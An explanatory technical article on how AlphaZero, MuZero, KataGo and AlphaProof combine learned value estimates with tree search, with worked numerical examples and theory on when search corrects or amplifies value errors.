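# Learned value networks and explicit search in AlphaZero, MuZero and KataGo

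## How the rules, the learned estimate and the search produce a move

AlphaZero, MuZero and KataGo are programs that play board games at a superhuman level. The artificial intelligence company DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which plays chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, in 2017. In 2019 it presented MuZero, which also plays Atari video games. David Wu released KataGo, an open-source program that plays only Go, the same year. All three choose moves by tree search, a programmed procedure that explores sequences of future moves. The search relies on a neural network that has learned to estimate who will win from an unfinished position. In the board games, the rules define what counts as a win, so the goal is not learned.

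The learned estimate is sometimes wrong. Looking further ahead may expose the error, or the error may pass through the search unchanged and affect the chosen move. Errors in the estimate may also cause search amplification, in which the program plays a worse move with search, or with more search, than it would have played without it. The effect of search on these errors became a more practical concern when *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reported attacking programs that won more than 97% of their games against KataGo while KataGo was searching enough to be superhuman.

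The common design began with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) described in October 2017. Two months later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the design to other games under the name AlphaZero. The journal version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues), followed in December 2018.

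### The rules and the terminal outcome

AlphaZero records the result of each finished game as a number z: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The number is always from one player's point of view, so a game that is +1 for White is −1 for Black. The program contains the rules of each game as ordinary code, which lists the legal moves, computes the position after a move, detects the end of the game and scores it. This code contains no advice on good play. MuZero instead learns its own model of the game and searches inside that model, as Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) explain in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*.

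Much of the evidence about errors in these programs comes from Go, so the reader needs to know a few of its rules. Black and White take turns placing stones on the 361 points of a 19 by 19 grid, and stones do not move once placed. The empty points next to a stone along the lines of the grid are its liberties. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group and share their liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group is captured and removed from the board. Most rule sets forbid a move that takes away the last liberty of the player's own stones without capturing anything, which *Monte-Carlo Game Tree Search* (Hsu, 2025) lists as suicide. The rules also forbid repeating an earlier board position.

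A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it even with best play. The usual way to live is to surround two separate empty spaces, which Go players call eyes. The opponent would have to fill both to capture the group, but filling either one alone is suicide. A group that cannot make two eyes or otherwise escape capture is dead, even while its stones are still on the board.

A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and KataGo score their training games by the Tromp-Taylor rules, a version of Go scoring written for computers. Each player gets a point for every stone they have on the board and every empty point that only their stones surround. Human players normally agree at the end which stones are dead and remove them before scoring. Tromp-Taylor scoring skips this step, so a dead enemy stone left inside an area prevents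 the empty points around it from counting. Silver and colleagues chose these rules for training AlphaGo Zero because human scoring gives no clear result when a game stops before the players have settled the boundaries, but they scored matches between programs by Chinese rules.

Black has the advantage of moving first, so the rules deduct points, called the komi, from Black's score. The komi in those matches was 7.5, which made a tie impossible. If the players divide the whole board, Black needs 185 of the 361 points to win.

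### The value network and the policy network

The rules assign no number to an unfinished position. In principle a program could play out every continuation to its end, but Go has roughly 10^172 possible positions, by an estimate that Wang and colleagues cite, so it has to work with a guess. Stockfish, the chess program that served as AlphaZero's main opponent, computed its guess from features that people had designed, such as material, pawn structure and the safety of the king, each with its own tuned weight. AlphaZero gets the guess from a deep neural network, which takes a position s and returns two things:

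(p, v) = f(s)

The number v(s) lies between −1 and +1 and estimates the average terminal outcome from that position, v(s) ≈ E[z | s]. In a game without draws, v = 0.5 corresponds to a 75% chance of winning, because 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Where draws occur, v = 0 can mean either a certain draw or a position that each side wins half the time. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a chess system modelled on AlphaZero. Its network predicts win, draw and loss probabilities separately, but the search receives only the win probability minus the loss probability.

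The other output, p, is a list of probabilities p(a|s), one for each possible move a. In Go the list has 362 entries, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The search uses these probabilities to concentrate on a few candidate moves.

The two outputs are usually called the value network and the policy network, although in AlphaZero they belong to a single network and share most of its layers. AlphaGo Zero's network receives only the stones of both players over the last eight positions and the colour to move. The architecture suits Go well because its layers combine neighbouring points, and liberties also depend on neighbouring points. Silver and colleagues kept nearly the same design for chess, even though a queen can cross the board in one move. They trained a separate network for each game, however, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on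 shogi cannot play Go well.

### One search, step by step

AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search before choosing a move, rather than just playing the move with the highest policy probability. The root of the tree is the current board position, and each branch is a move. For every move a from a position s, the program stores four numbers: the prior probability P(s,a), which the policy network outputs; the visit count N(s,a), which is the number of times the search has gone down that branch; the sum W(s,a) of the values found below it; and the mean of those values, Q(s,a) = W(s,a) / N(s,a).

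One visit starts at the root and walks down the tree. At each position it follows the move with the highest score

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

where N(s) is the number of visits to all moves from s together. The first term favours moves that have done well so far. The other is an exploration bonus, large for moves with a high prior probability and few visits. As a move collects visits its bonus shrinks, and Q increasingly decides. The constant c sets the balance between them. In AlphaZero it is not strictly constant: according to ÚFAL's *NPFL122, Lecture 10* (2021), a course at Charles University in Prague, it starts at 1.25 and grows slowly with the number of visits, a choice for which the lecture found no supporting experiments. On its formula c is still only about 1.29 after 800 visits.

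When it is the opponent's turn, the search selects moves by the same rule, with values from the opponent's perspective. It therefore uses the program's own network to simulate the opponent's replies, regardless of who the actual opponent is.

The walk ends when it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, called a leaf. The program adds the leaf to the tree (expansion) and runs the network on it once (evaluation). The policy output gives the prior probabilities for the moves from the new position, and the value output gives v. AlphaGo Zero starts each of these moves with no visits and a Q of 0, the value of an even game. If the program is well ahead, an untried move starts with a lower Q than the tried ones, and if its prior probability is also tiny, the search may not visit it for a long time.

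The search uses the network's estimate at every leaf except a finished game, where it uses the actual result. The *Alphazero Primer*, a guide from the open-source chess project Leela Chess Zero, explains this rule. Final results enter the search directly only at these leaves. Earlier versions of AlphaGo mixed the value network's estimate with the results of rollouts, quick simulated games played to the end, so some information from finished games reached every part of the tree. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero dropped the rollouts. In the opening of a Go game, the end is far beyond the reach of the search, so practically every value in the tree is a network estimate.

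The last step is the backup, in which the program goes back up the path it has just taken. For each move on the path, it adds one to the visit count, adds v to the sum W and recomputes Q. It flips the sign of v at every move because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

Suppose a search with c = 1 has made 16 visits to three moves from the root, so that √N(s) = 4.

| Move | P | Visits | Q | Exploration bonus | Score | Score one visit later |
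|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

B has the highest score, so the next visit goes to B. Suppose it reaches a new leaf that the network values at 0.20 from the point of view of the player at the root. B's mean falls from 0.60 to (5 × 0.60 + 0.20) / 6, about 0.53. Its bonus also falls, because B now has six visits, so the following visit goes to A. The calculation is the same whether or not 0.20 is an accurate estimate. If it is much too low, only further visits below B, with better estimates at other leaves, can correct B's mean.

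When the search has used up its budget, the program chooses by visit counts and not by Q. With 10, 6 and 1 visits it plays A in a match. It would have played A one visit earlier as well, although B then had the better mean. A mean over few visits is fragile: the leaf that cost B 0.07 would have cost A only about 0.03. In training games the program draws its move at random, with probabilities in proportion to

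π(a) ∝ N(s,a)^(1/τ)

where the temperature τ controls how closely the draw follows the counts. At τ = 1 the probabilities here are 59%, 35% and 6%; as τ approaches zero, the most visited move wins every time. Once the program has moved, it keeps the part of the tree below the chosen move and starts the next search from there.

Stockfish's alpha-beta search computes a minimax value, the result of the line in which both sides always take the move that is best for them by the program's evaluation. A single leaf can therefore determine the value of the root. AlphaZero instead averages over all the leaves below a move. Silver and colleagues suggest that the network's errors tend to cancel in such an average, whereas minimax passes the largest of them up to the root. This is plausible for errors that vary from leaf to leaf, but less so for an error that all the leaves share. In the 2018 matches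 AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 60 million, and compensated by searching more selectively.

### Training by self-play

The network starts with random weights and no example games. The program learns from self-play, games in which it plays both sides. It runs a full search for every move, with 1,600 visits in AlphaGo Zero and 800 in AlphaZero. To keep the games varied, it mixes random noise into the prior probabilities at the root, with a weight of one quarter in AlphaGo Zero. It stores each position with the search probabilities π and, once the game ends, the outcome z from the point of view of the player to move in that position.

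Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

with the sum running over all moves a. The first term is the squared difference between the predicted and the actual result. A position with v = 0.3 that ends in a loss contributes (−1 − 0.3)² = 1.69. Since similar positions sometimes lead to wins and sometimes to losses, the network does best on this term by predicting their average: if 65% are wins and the rest losses, the loss is lowest at v = 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3. The middle term, a cross-entropy, is lowest when the policy network's probabilities equal those of the search. In the example above, training would push p for move B up from 0.30 towards 0.35 and p for move C down from 0.10 towards 0.06. The last term keeps the weights small, so that the network does not simply memorise its games, and λ is a small constant, 0.0001 in AlphaGo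 Zero.

The policy network thus learns to reproduce in one step the result of a search that took hundreds, and the next search starts from better suggestions. Silver and colleagues describe this as a form of policy iteration, a classical method that alternates between estimating how good a way of playing is and improving it. Here the improvement comes from the search and the estimate from the results of self-play games. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network started generating the games only after winning more than 55% of 400 test games against the current best. AlphaZero omits the test and always plays with the latest weights. In the 2018 version, its training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go, with 5,000 specialised processors used only to generate games.

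Some values of z come from games that were not played to the end. To save computing time, AlphaGo Zero resigns when its own estimates fall below a threshold, and the resigned game counts as a loss. The network's estimates therefore help to determine some of the labels it learns from. To limit the number of wrong labels, Silver and colleagues had the program play 10% of games to the end regardless, and set the threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations gave up a game the program could have won. AlphaZero recorded a draw when a chess or shogi game reached a maximum length.

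Self-play also determines what v means. The value network learns to predict the results of games in which both sides use essentially the same network and search, so v(s) estimates how the game would end if the program continued against a copy of itself. It does not estimate the result with perfect play, which for any position is fixed as a win, a draw or a loss, or the result against another opponent, who may play moves that the copy would never choose.

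A value error is the difference between v(s) and the position's true value. True value can mean either the result under perfect play or the expected result against the actual opponent, and the two can differ widely. Suppose a position is lost against perfect play, but every living opponent misplays it. An estimate of 0.9 is then far from the perfect-play result but close to the expected result against those opponents. Against an opponent who knew the winning method, the estimate would be badly wrong by both standards.

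Self-play also corrects the network only on positions that come up in its games, or on positions similar enough for the corrections to carry over. AlphaGo Zero mastered ladders late in its training, although they are among the first things a human beginner learns. In a ladder, one player keeps threatening capture along a diagonal that may run across the whole board. Wang and colleagues expect that self-play has already removed most weaknesses that are easy to find. A weakness that hardly ever arises in self-play could remain however long the training continues.

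### Elo ratings

The papers on these programs report playing strength in Elo points, a rating system that originated in chess. Only differences between ratings matter. If two players have ratings R(a) and R(b), the probability that a beats b is

1 / (1 + 10^((R(b) − R(a)) / 400))

A lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four, and a lead of 400 about ten in eleven. (The AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero papers print the formula with the number e in place of 10, which would make 200 points worth only 62%; the 75% that Silver and colleagues state in the text fits base 10.)

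In a tournament with five seconds a move, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 and AlphaGo Master 4,858. Master was an earlier program that had beaten top professionals 60 to 0 online. With a lead of 327 points, AlphaGo Zero should win 87% of games between them, and it won 89 of 100 in a separate match with two hours a side. AlphaGo Zero's network alone, playing the move it gave the highest probability with no search, was rated 3,055.

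When most games are draws, a player can win nearly all the decisive games and still have only a small rating lead. In the 2018 chess match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It won about 26 of every 27 games that had a winner, but with a draw counted as half a win, it scored 57%, a lead of only about 50 rating points. Ratings also depend on who plays whom. Ratings based only on games between versions of one program come out unrealistically high, so Silver and colleagues included AlphaGo's matches against the human professionals Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in their calculation.

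The formula also assumes that strength is a single quantity, so a player who beats a strong opponent should beat a weak one even more easily. Wang and colleagues' attacking programs violate this assumption because they beat KataGo, which is stronger than human professionals, but lose to human amateurs.

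## Where each program stores its goal

AlphaZero, MuZero and KataGo all learn from the results of finished games, but not all of them use the rules of the game during search. If a search can reach a position where the rules give the actual result, it can use that result instead of a wrong estimate. So it matters which parts of the goal a program computes from the rules and which it only estimates.

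### AlphaZero's rules inside the search

AlphaZero's search uses the programmed rules to compute the position after each move, to remove illegal moves from the policy network's suggestions, and to detect finished games, where the actual result replaces the value estimate v. Schrittwieser and colleagues list these three uses to show what MuZero does without.

The value network can therefore misjudge a finished position without affecting play. Suppose White can checkmate in one move, but the network would rate the final position as bad for White. Every visit to the mating move returns +1, so Q for that move is exactly 1. Several moves earlier, White is less protected from the network's errors, because the search must first find the mate.

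### MuZero's learned model

Below the root, MuZero's search contains no programmed rules. Three learned functions, trained together, take their place:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

MuZero's representation function h converts the observations up to time t, such as the last eight Go positions, into an array of numbers called a hidden state. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible move a, and returns the next hidden state and a predicted immediate reward r, such as the points an action earns in an Atari game. The prediction function f computes a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's network does, but from a hidden state instead of a board. To look three moves ahead, MuZero applies h once and g three times, without constructing the boards in between.

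Training connects this chain to real games. The program picks a position from a stored game, applies h, and then feeds g the next five moves of that game. This produces six sets of predictions, for k = 0 to 5. The loss compares each set with what happened at that point:

l = Σₖ [ lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖²

Here u is the actual reward from the game, z is the target for the value and π contains the search probabilities. The last term keeps the weights θ small, as in AlphaZero. For board games, Schrittwieser and colleagues omit the reward term, set z to the final result and use the squared error (z − v)² as the value term. The loss is then essentially AlphaZero's, applied to six successive predictions instead of one.

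In board games, MuZero uses the true result only during training, through z. The paper's appendix states that the search uses the network's value for finished positions, as it does for any other position, and may continue past the end of the game. To make this harmless, the designers treat the end of a game as an absorbing state in training, which no further move can change. The network should then predict the same value for every imaginary move after the end.

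Suppose a line of play ends in a loss, but the network values the final position at 0.6. AlphaZero would pass −1 back up the tree. MuZero would pass back 0.6, or whatever values the network gives to the imaginary moves that follow, and visiting that ending again would not reveal the real result. Only more training on similar endings can correct the network's estimate.

An ordinary game program runs the actual game for MuZero. It supplies the legal moves at the root of the search tree, carries out the chosen move and determines the result. Schrittwieser and colleagues describe MuZero as playing without any knowledge of the game rules, but this is true only of the search below the root. Nothing blocks an illegal move there, but the network soon learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its training games.

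MuZero's designers also used their knowledge of chess when they chose the network's input. MuZero receives the last 100 chess positions, compared with eight for AlphaZero, so that it can predict draws correctly. A player may claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, which spans 100 positions. AlphaZero can detect such a draw by applying the rules during its search, whereas MuZero has to infer it from the history.

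In Atari games, even the training targets are partly estimates. An episode can last up to 30 minutes, so MuZero does not wait for the end but uses the target

zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₜ₊ₙ + γⁿνₜ₊ₙ

with n = 10. The terms in u are points that the game really awarded. The last term, ν, is the search's own estimate of the value ten steps later. The discount γ is 0.997, and 0.997¹⁰ is about 0.97, so ν enters the target at 97% of its size. An error in ν thus becomes part of what the value network learns. The rewards inside the search tree are predictions as well, since they come from g.

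### Value equivalence

MuZero's hidden states do not have to resemble a board or screen image, or hold enough information to reconstruct one, because no term in the loss compares them with one. Many earlier learned models predicted future images pixel by pixel. Schrittwieser and colleagues argue that such models use most of their capacity on detail that may be irrelevant, and that planning with whole images takes too much computation in large problems.

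MuZero's model is meant to be value equivalent to the real environment, which means that any sequence of actions from the same real state earns the same total reward in both. Planning in such a model is as good as planning in the real environment, even if the model's states look nothing like real ones. For example, if two Go positions differ only in how some dead stones are arranged, and the difference can never affect the result, the model may represent both positions by the same hidden state.

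The predictron, a 2017 DeepMind model, was the first to use this idea, but it predicted values without considering actions. Later systems added actions, and Schrittwieser and colleagues name value prediction networks (2017) as perhaps the closest precursor to MuZero. MuZero added a policy prediction to guide the search.

Training only approximates value equivalence, because the definition covers every sequence of actions and the loss covers only those that occurred in stored games. If a reply never occurs in self-play, no term of the loss directly measures the model's error in predicting what follows it. MuZero can therefore be wrong about such a reply because g produces a misleading hidden state or because f misjudges an adequate one. AlphaZero can make only the second kind of error, since it computes the next position from the rules of the game. MuZero still matched AlphaZero's playing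 strength in all three board games.

### KataGo's utility function

KataGo searches with programmed rules, as AlphaZero does, but its search does not simply maximise the probability of winning. It maximises a utility, a number that combines the result with the size of the win or loss. Let x be the final score difference in points, positive if the program wins. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, defines the two parts of the utility as

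u_win(x) = +1 for a win, −1 for a loss

u_score(x) = c_score · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀) / b)

KataGo's search maximises the expected sum of a win/loss utility and a score utility. The score utility's weight, c_score, was 0.5 for the first two days of KataGo's 19-day main training run and 0.4 afterwards. Its centre, x₀, is the average final score that the network predicts at the root, and the program resets it at the start of every search. The board width, b, is 19 on a full-sized board.

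The arctangent levels off for large scores, so u_score always lies between −0.4 and +0.4 when c_score is 0.4. Every win then has a utility above 0.6 and every loss a utility below −0.6, so a win always ranks above a loss regardless of the score margin.

In an unfinished game, however, extra points can outweigh a somewhat lower chance of winning. Suppose KataGo expects to win by 10 points on a full-sized board, so that x₀ = 10. Move A keeps the 10-point lead and wins 98% of the time. Move B raises the expected lead to 20 points but wins only 95% of the time. If we ignore the spread of possible scores, the utilities are:

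- A: (0.98 − 0.02) + 0 = 0.96
- B: (0.95 − 0.05) + 0.4 · (2/π) · arctan(10/19) ≈ 0.90 + 0.12 = 1.02

The search would favour B. In this example, 10 extra points are worth about six percentage points of winning probability.

Wu added the score term to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for playing handicap games, in which the weaker player starts with extra stones. A program that maximises only its winning probability has little basis for choosing between moves when they all win easily or all lose.

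Part of this objective is learned, because x₀ comes from the network. A 10-point win has a score utility of 0 if the network predicted a 10-point win, but about 0.12 if it predicted an even game. At unfinished positions, the network predicts the mean and standard deviation of the final score, and the program averages u_score over a normal distribution with those two values.

### Rules as inputs, and more detailed results

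KataGo's network also receives the rules of the current game as inputs. One input is the komi, and others encode which version of the rule against repeating positions applies and whether suicide is legal. These settings can change who wins. For example, if Black finishes seven points ahead on the board, Black wins with a komi of 6.5 but loses with a komi of 7.5.

Wu randomised the settings in self-play so that the network would learn how they affect the result. The komi usually varied around 7 with a standard deviation of 1, but in 5% of games the standard deviation was 10. Board sizes ranged from 9 by 9 to 19 by 19. The same network therefore learned to estimate the result under many versions of the goal.

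Wu also gave KataGo some programmed knowledge of Go. AlphaGo Zero had to discover ladders through self-play, but KataGo's input marks the stones that a ladder can capture. It also marks pass-alive areas, which a known algorithm can prove safe even if the opponent makes any number of moves in a row. KataGo changes the Tromp-Taylor rules in training so that a player need not capture dead stones inside such an area before scoring. Without the game-specific inputs and two small adjustments to how games end, KataGo took about 1.55 times as long to reach the same rating.

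AlphaZero learns values from only one noisy number per finished game, the result. A player who loses because of one misjudged corner gets the same −1 as a player who loses everywhere. KataGo's network also learns to predict the final score and who will own each point on the board, so if it misjudges a corner, the training error is tied to the points in that corner. When Wu removed these extra targets, KataGo needed about 1.65 times as long to reach the same rating.

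KataGo also produces more finished games from the same computation. In the main run, it used a full search on only a quarter of its turns and a fast search on the rest. The limits were 600 visits for full searches and 100 for fast ones, later raised to 1,000 and 200. It trained only on positions that got a full search. Value training needs many game results, which can come from slightly weaker play, while policy training needs deep searches.

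Unlike AlphaGo Zero, KataGo plays its training games to the end instead of resigning, so almost all of its labels come from real results. At 2.5% of positions, however, the program creates a side branch by trying an alternative move, and there the target is the search's estimated winning chance instead of the game result. KataGo speeds up lopsided games by searching less, and it records fewer of their positions.

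### How KataGo adjusts its estimates during search

Some of KataGo's changes to the search help it notice good moves that the network underrates. Where AlphaGo Zero gives every untried move a Q of 0, KataGo starts from the value V of the current position and subtracts a small penalty:

V − 0.2 · √P_explored

P_explored is the total prior probability of the moves already tried. If they hold 64% of it, the penalty is 0.16.

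Wu also found in informal tests that a good but unexpected move could receive a poor first estimate, and the search then ignored it. In training, KataGo therefore gives each root move it has already tried at least √(2·P·N) visits, where P is the move's prior probability and N is the total number of visits so far. A move with P = 0.02 gets about five visits out of 600. Before training the policy network, the program removes these forced visits from the target unless the search found the move to be good.

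In normal play, the search can miss such a move. KataGo's methods document shows a position in which an older network gave the correct move a prior probability of 0.008%. With KataGo's constant of 1.1, that move's exploration bonus is only about 0.003 after 1,000 visits to the other moves, so the search is unlikely to try it unless the other moves look almost equally bad.

The same document describes subtree value bias correction, which adjusts the value estimates directly. The network may misjudge a tactic in the same way each time it appears in the tree. After searching deeper in one place, the program can use what it found to adjust estimates elsewhere.

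For each position n in the tree with moves below it, KataGo computes

error(n) = u(n) − ū(n)

where u(n) is the network's own estimate of the utility and ū(n) is the average that the search found below n. The program then groups positions that probably involve the same tactic. Positions in a group B have the same last two move locations, the same player to have moved last and the same pattern of stones in the 5 by 5 area around the last move, along with a few details about threatened captures and repetition. The average error of the group is

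bias(B) = Σ error(n) · m(n)^0.8 / Σ m(n)^0.8

where m(n) is the number of visits below n. When the search evaluates a position in the group, it subtracts 0.35 · bias(B) from the network's estimate.

Suppose a group contains two positions. The network valued the first at 0.50, but 100 visits below it averaged 0.10, an error of 0.40. It valued the second at 0.30, and 10 visits below it averaged 0.20, an error of 0.10. The errors have weights of about 39.8 and 6.3, so their weighted average, the bias, is about 0.36. A new position in the group with a network estimate of 0.45 then enters the search as 0.45 − 0.35 × 0.36, or about 0.32.

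The developers measured a gain of 30 to 60 Elo points from this method. KataGo applies the correction to a new leaf only if the game has not ended there, which implies that, like AlphaZero, it takes the value of a finished position from the rules.

Since version 1.9.0, released in June 2021, KataGo has also given some visits more weight than others. The network predicts how far its short-term value estimate will be from the values that the search reports over roughly the next six turns. The larger the predicted error, the less weight KataGo gives the visit. Suppose an uncertain leaf with value 0.6 gets a weight of 0.5 and a confident leaf with value 0 gets a weight of 2. Their weighted average is 0.12, whereas equal weights would give 0.30. According to the developers, the predicted uncertainty rises when a fight breaks out and falls once it is settled.

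The same release scales the exploration constant with the variation among the values below a position, so the search explores more widely when those values differ greatly. Together the two changes made KataGo about 75 Elo stronger than the previous release, or about 50 Elo stronger than that release with a better-tuned constant.

The bias correction and the uncertainty weights both measure error against a deeper search, but the deeper values come from the same network. Suppose the network evaluates a doomed group of stones as safe in every position that the search reaches. Then u(n) and ū(n) are nearly equal, the measured error is close to zero, and the correction has almost no effect. If searches on later turns also give similar values, the network may learn to predict a small error, and the program would give these wrong estimates extra weight. The two methods can help with errors that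 a slightly deeper search reveals, but they do little about errors that persist throughout the tree.

### AlphaProof and the proof checker

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system inspired by AlphaZero, searches for mathematical proofs instead of winning moves. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues built it around Lean, a computer language in which a program can check every step of a proof (*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, 2025).

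A position in AlphaProof's search is a list of the facts already known and the statements still to prove. A move is a tactic, a short command that changes the list, for example by introducing a new number or splitting a statement into cases. Lean carries out each tactic, so the transition rules are programmed. A neural network suggests tactics and estimates a value, much as AlphaZero's does.

AlphaProof's value measures how much work remains. Each tactic has a reward of −1, so a proof that needs seven more tactics has a return of −7. If a proof splits into independent parts, AlphaProof counts only the longest, so parts that need three and seven tactics have a combined return of −7, not −10.

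When the search finds a complete proof, Lean's kernel, the part of the software that verifies proofs, must accept it. Errors in the value network can't make the kernel accept a false proof, but they can hinder the search. If the network rates a dead end too high, AlphaProof wastes computation there. If it rates a promising line too low, the search may run out of time before it finds a proof that exists.

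Search can still require a lot of computation. Hubert and colleagues compared searches that used 2 minutes and 12 hours of processor time per problem on past International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The 360-fold increase raised the share of number theory problems solved from 38.6% to 61.3%, but the share of combinatorics problems only from 11.2% to 13.5%. Poor suggestions from the policy and errors in the value could both contribute to the remaining failures, and these percentages do not distinguish between them. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, using several days of computation.

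Go's test of success is as exact as a proof check, but a Go program gets the true result only after it has played its moves. It cannot take back a move it chose because of an error in its value estimate. AlphaProof is protected against such errors because it can discard any number of failed attempts and submit only a complete proof that has passed the check.

However, the kernel checks a proof only against the formal statement, not whether that statement matches the problem someone meant to pose. For training, a language model translated about one million problems from ordinary mathematical language into about 80 million formal statements. Hubert and colleagues kept inaccurate translations, since AlphaProof can learn from proving or disproving any valid statement. But a correct proof of a mistranslated statement would be useless to someone who wants the original problem solved. The researchers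 had people formalise the test problems by hand.

### Comparison of the designs

MuZero has two rows because its treatment of rewards differs between board games and Atari.

| Program | Terminal outcome | Transition rules | Value | Search | Where the true outcome is applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Win, draw or loss under programmed rules | Programmed | Learned estimate of the result | Tree search over real positions | In training, and at finished positions in the search |
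| MuZero, board games | Win, draw or loss under the rules of the actual game | Learned; legal moves supplied only at the root | Learned estimate of the result, from a hidden state | Tree search over hidden states | In training only |
| MuZero, Atari | Total points in the actual game | Learned | Learned estimate of future points, with later points discounted | Tree search over hidden states | In training only, mixed with the search's own estimates |
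| KataGo | Win or loss, plus a bounded term for the score | Programmed; rule settings and komi are also network inputs | Learned estimates of the result and score, adjusted during search | Tree search over real positions | In training, and apparently at finished positions in the search |
| AlphaProof | A complete proof that Lean accepts | Programmed in Lean | Learned estimate of the tactics still needed | Tree search over partial proofs | In training, and in the check of every complete proof |

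## What theory says about search with an imperfect estimate

All these programs rely on search to make better decisions than the network would alone. Theory gives conditions that guarantee this improvement. It also describes several ways search can amplify the effect of value errors, and one case where more search leads to worse decisions even though every value is correct.

"True value" has two meanings in this research, neither of which refers to a particular opponent. In results on policy improvement, it is the expected result if the rest of the game is played as the program would play it, while in work on lookahead pathology, it is the result under perfect play.

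### When search improves on the policy network

Suppose the policy network gives move a the probability π(a), and the true value of the move is q(a). A program that drew its moves from π without searching would earn Σ π(a) q(a) on average. A search produces a policy improvement if the move A that it chooses satisfies

E[q(A)] ≥ Σ π(a) q(a)

If the program knew the value q(a) of every move, it could play the best one and do at least as well as the policy, whose expected value is an average over the moves. But Go has up to 362 moves, and a short search examines only some of them. *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) uses a three-move example to show that a search can then do worse than the policy alone, even if every value it finds is correct.

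| Move | Policy probability | True value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 |

The policy alone scores 0.2 on average. A search that examines only the two most probable moves misses C and scores 0. AlphaZero's selection rule also gives its first two visits to A and B here, unless the noise that the program adds in training happens to favour C. This failure involves no value error, so it is not search amplification.

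Danihelka and colleagues remove the problem by choosing the moves to examine at random. For each move, the program draws a random number g(a) from the Gumbel distribution, a standard distribution with a useful property: the move with the highest g(a) + log π(a) is a random draw from π. The program examines the n moves with the highest sums and plays the one that maximises

g(a) + log π(a) + σ(q(a))

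where σ is any increasing function.

This improves the policy because the n moves always include a₀, the move that the policy alone would have played with the same random numbers. If the program plays another move, a₁, then a₁ has a lower g(a) + log π(a) than a₀, so its q must be higher. The program's move is therefore at least as good as a₀ for every set of random numbers, and so also on average.

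The proof assumes the true q. If the program uses an estimate Q instead, the same steps prove only that a₁ has the higher estimate. When Q is too high for a₁, the search may replace a good move with a worse one. Danihelka and colleagues state that their guarantee of improvement assumes correct action values.

The guarantee also does not cover an opponent who replies differently from the program.

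In practice, failing to examine enough moves matters mostly in small searches. On a 9 by 9 board, the usual MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer visits per move, while the Gumbel version learned with two. On a full-sized board with 400 visits, the usual version learned well and the Gumbel version was at least as strong.

### How visits shift weight from the policy to the values

AlphaZero's selection rule started as a handmade formula. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, show that it approximately solves a well-defined problem. As the search proceeds, the share of visits that each move receives follows the probabilities y that maximise

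Σ y(a) Q(a) − λ · KL(π, y)

The sum is the average search value under y. KL(π, y), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far y departs from the policy network's probabilities and is zero when the two are equal. The weight λ determines how much a departure costs:

λ = c · √N / (|A| + N)

where N is the number of visits, |A| the number of possible moves and c the exploration constant. For large N, λ shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so the policy counts for less and the search values count for more. The solution is

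y(a) = λ · π(a) / (α − Q(a))

with α chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose there are two moves, X and Y, and c = 1. The policy gives X a probability of 90% and Y 10%, but the search estimates a value of 0.40 for X and 0.50 for Y. If these values do not change as visits accumulate, the formula gives the following shares.

| Visits | Share of X | Share of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 68% | 32% |
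| 1,000 | 27% | 73% |
| 10,000 | 9% | 91% |

The program plays the most visited move, so it switches from X to Y at about 250 visits. If Y is better, the search has corrected the policy. But if Y only looks better because of a value error that further visits do not remove, the program plays the right move with 100 visits and the wrong one with 1,000. This effect, called search amplification, requires only a good policy and a persistent value error.

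The visit counts only approximate this solution. If the ideal probabilities stay fixed, the two differ by at most (|A| − 1) / (|A| + N) for any move. With Go's 362 moves, this limit is 0.31 after 800 visits, which guarantees little, and 0.004 after 100,000. Grill and colleagues also point out that after the search finds a promising leaf, it may need many more visits before the counts reflect its value.

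The policy can thus protect a program against bad value estimates. Danihelka and colleagues saw a sign of this in the Atari game Beam Rider, where the program cannot observe the complete state. Their program scored worse when they greatly increased the weight of the value estimates relative to the policy.

### Choosing the highest of several estimates

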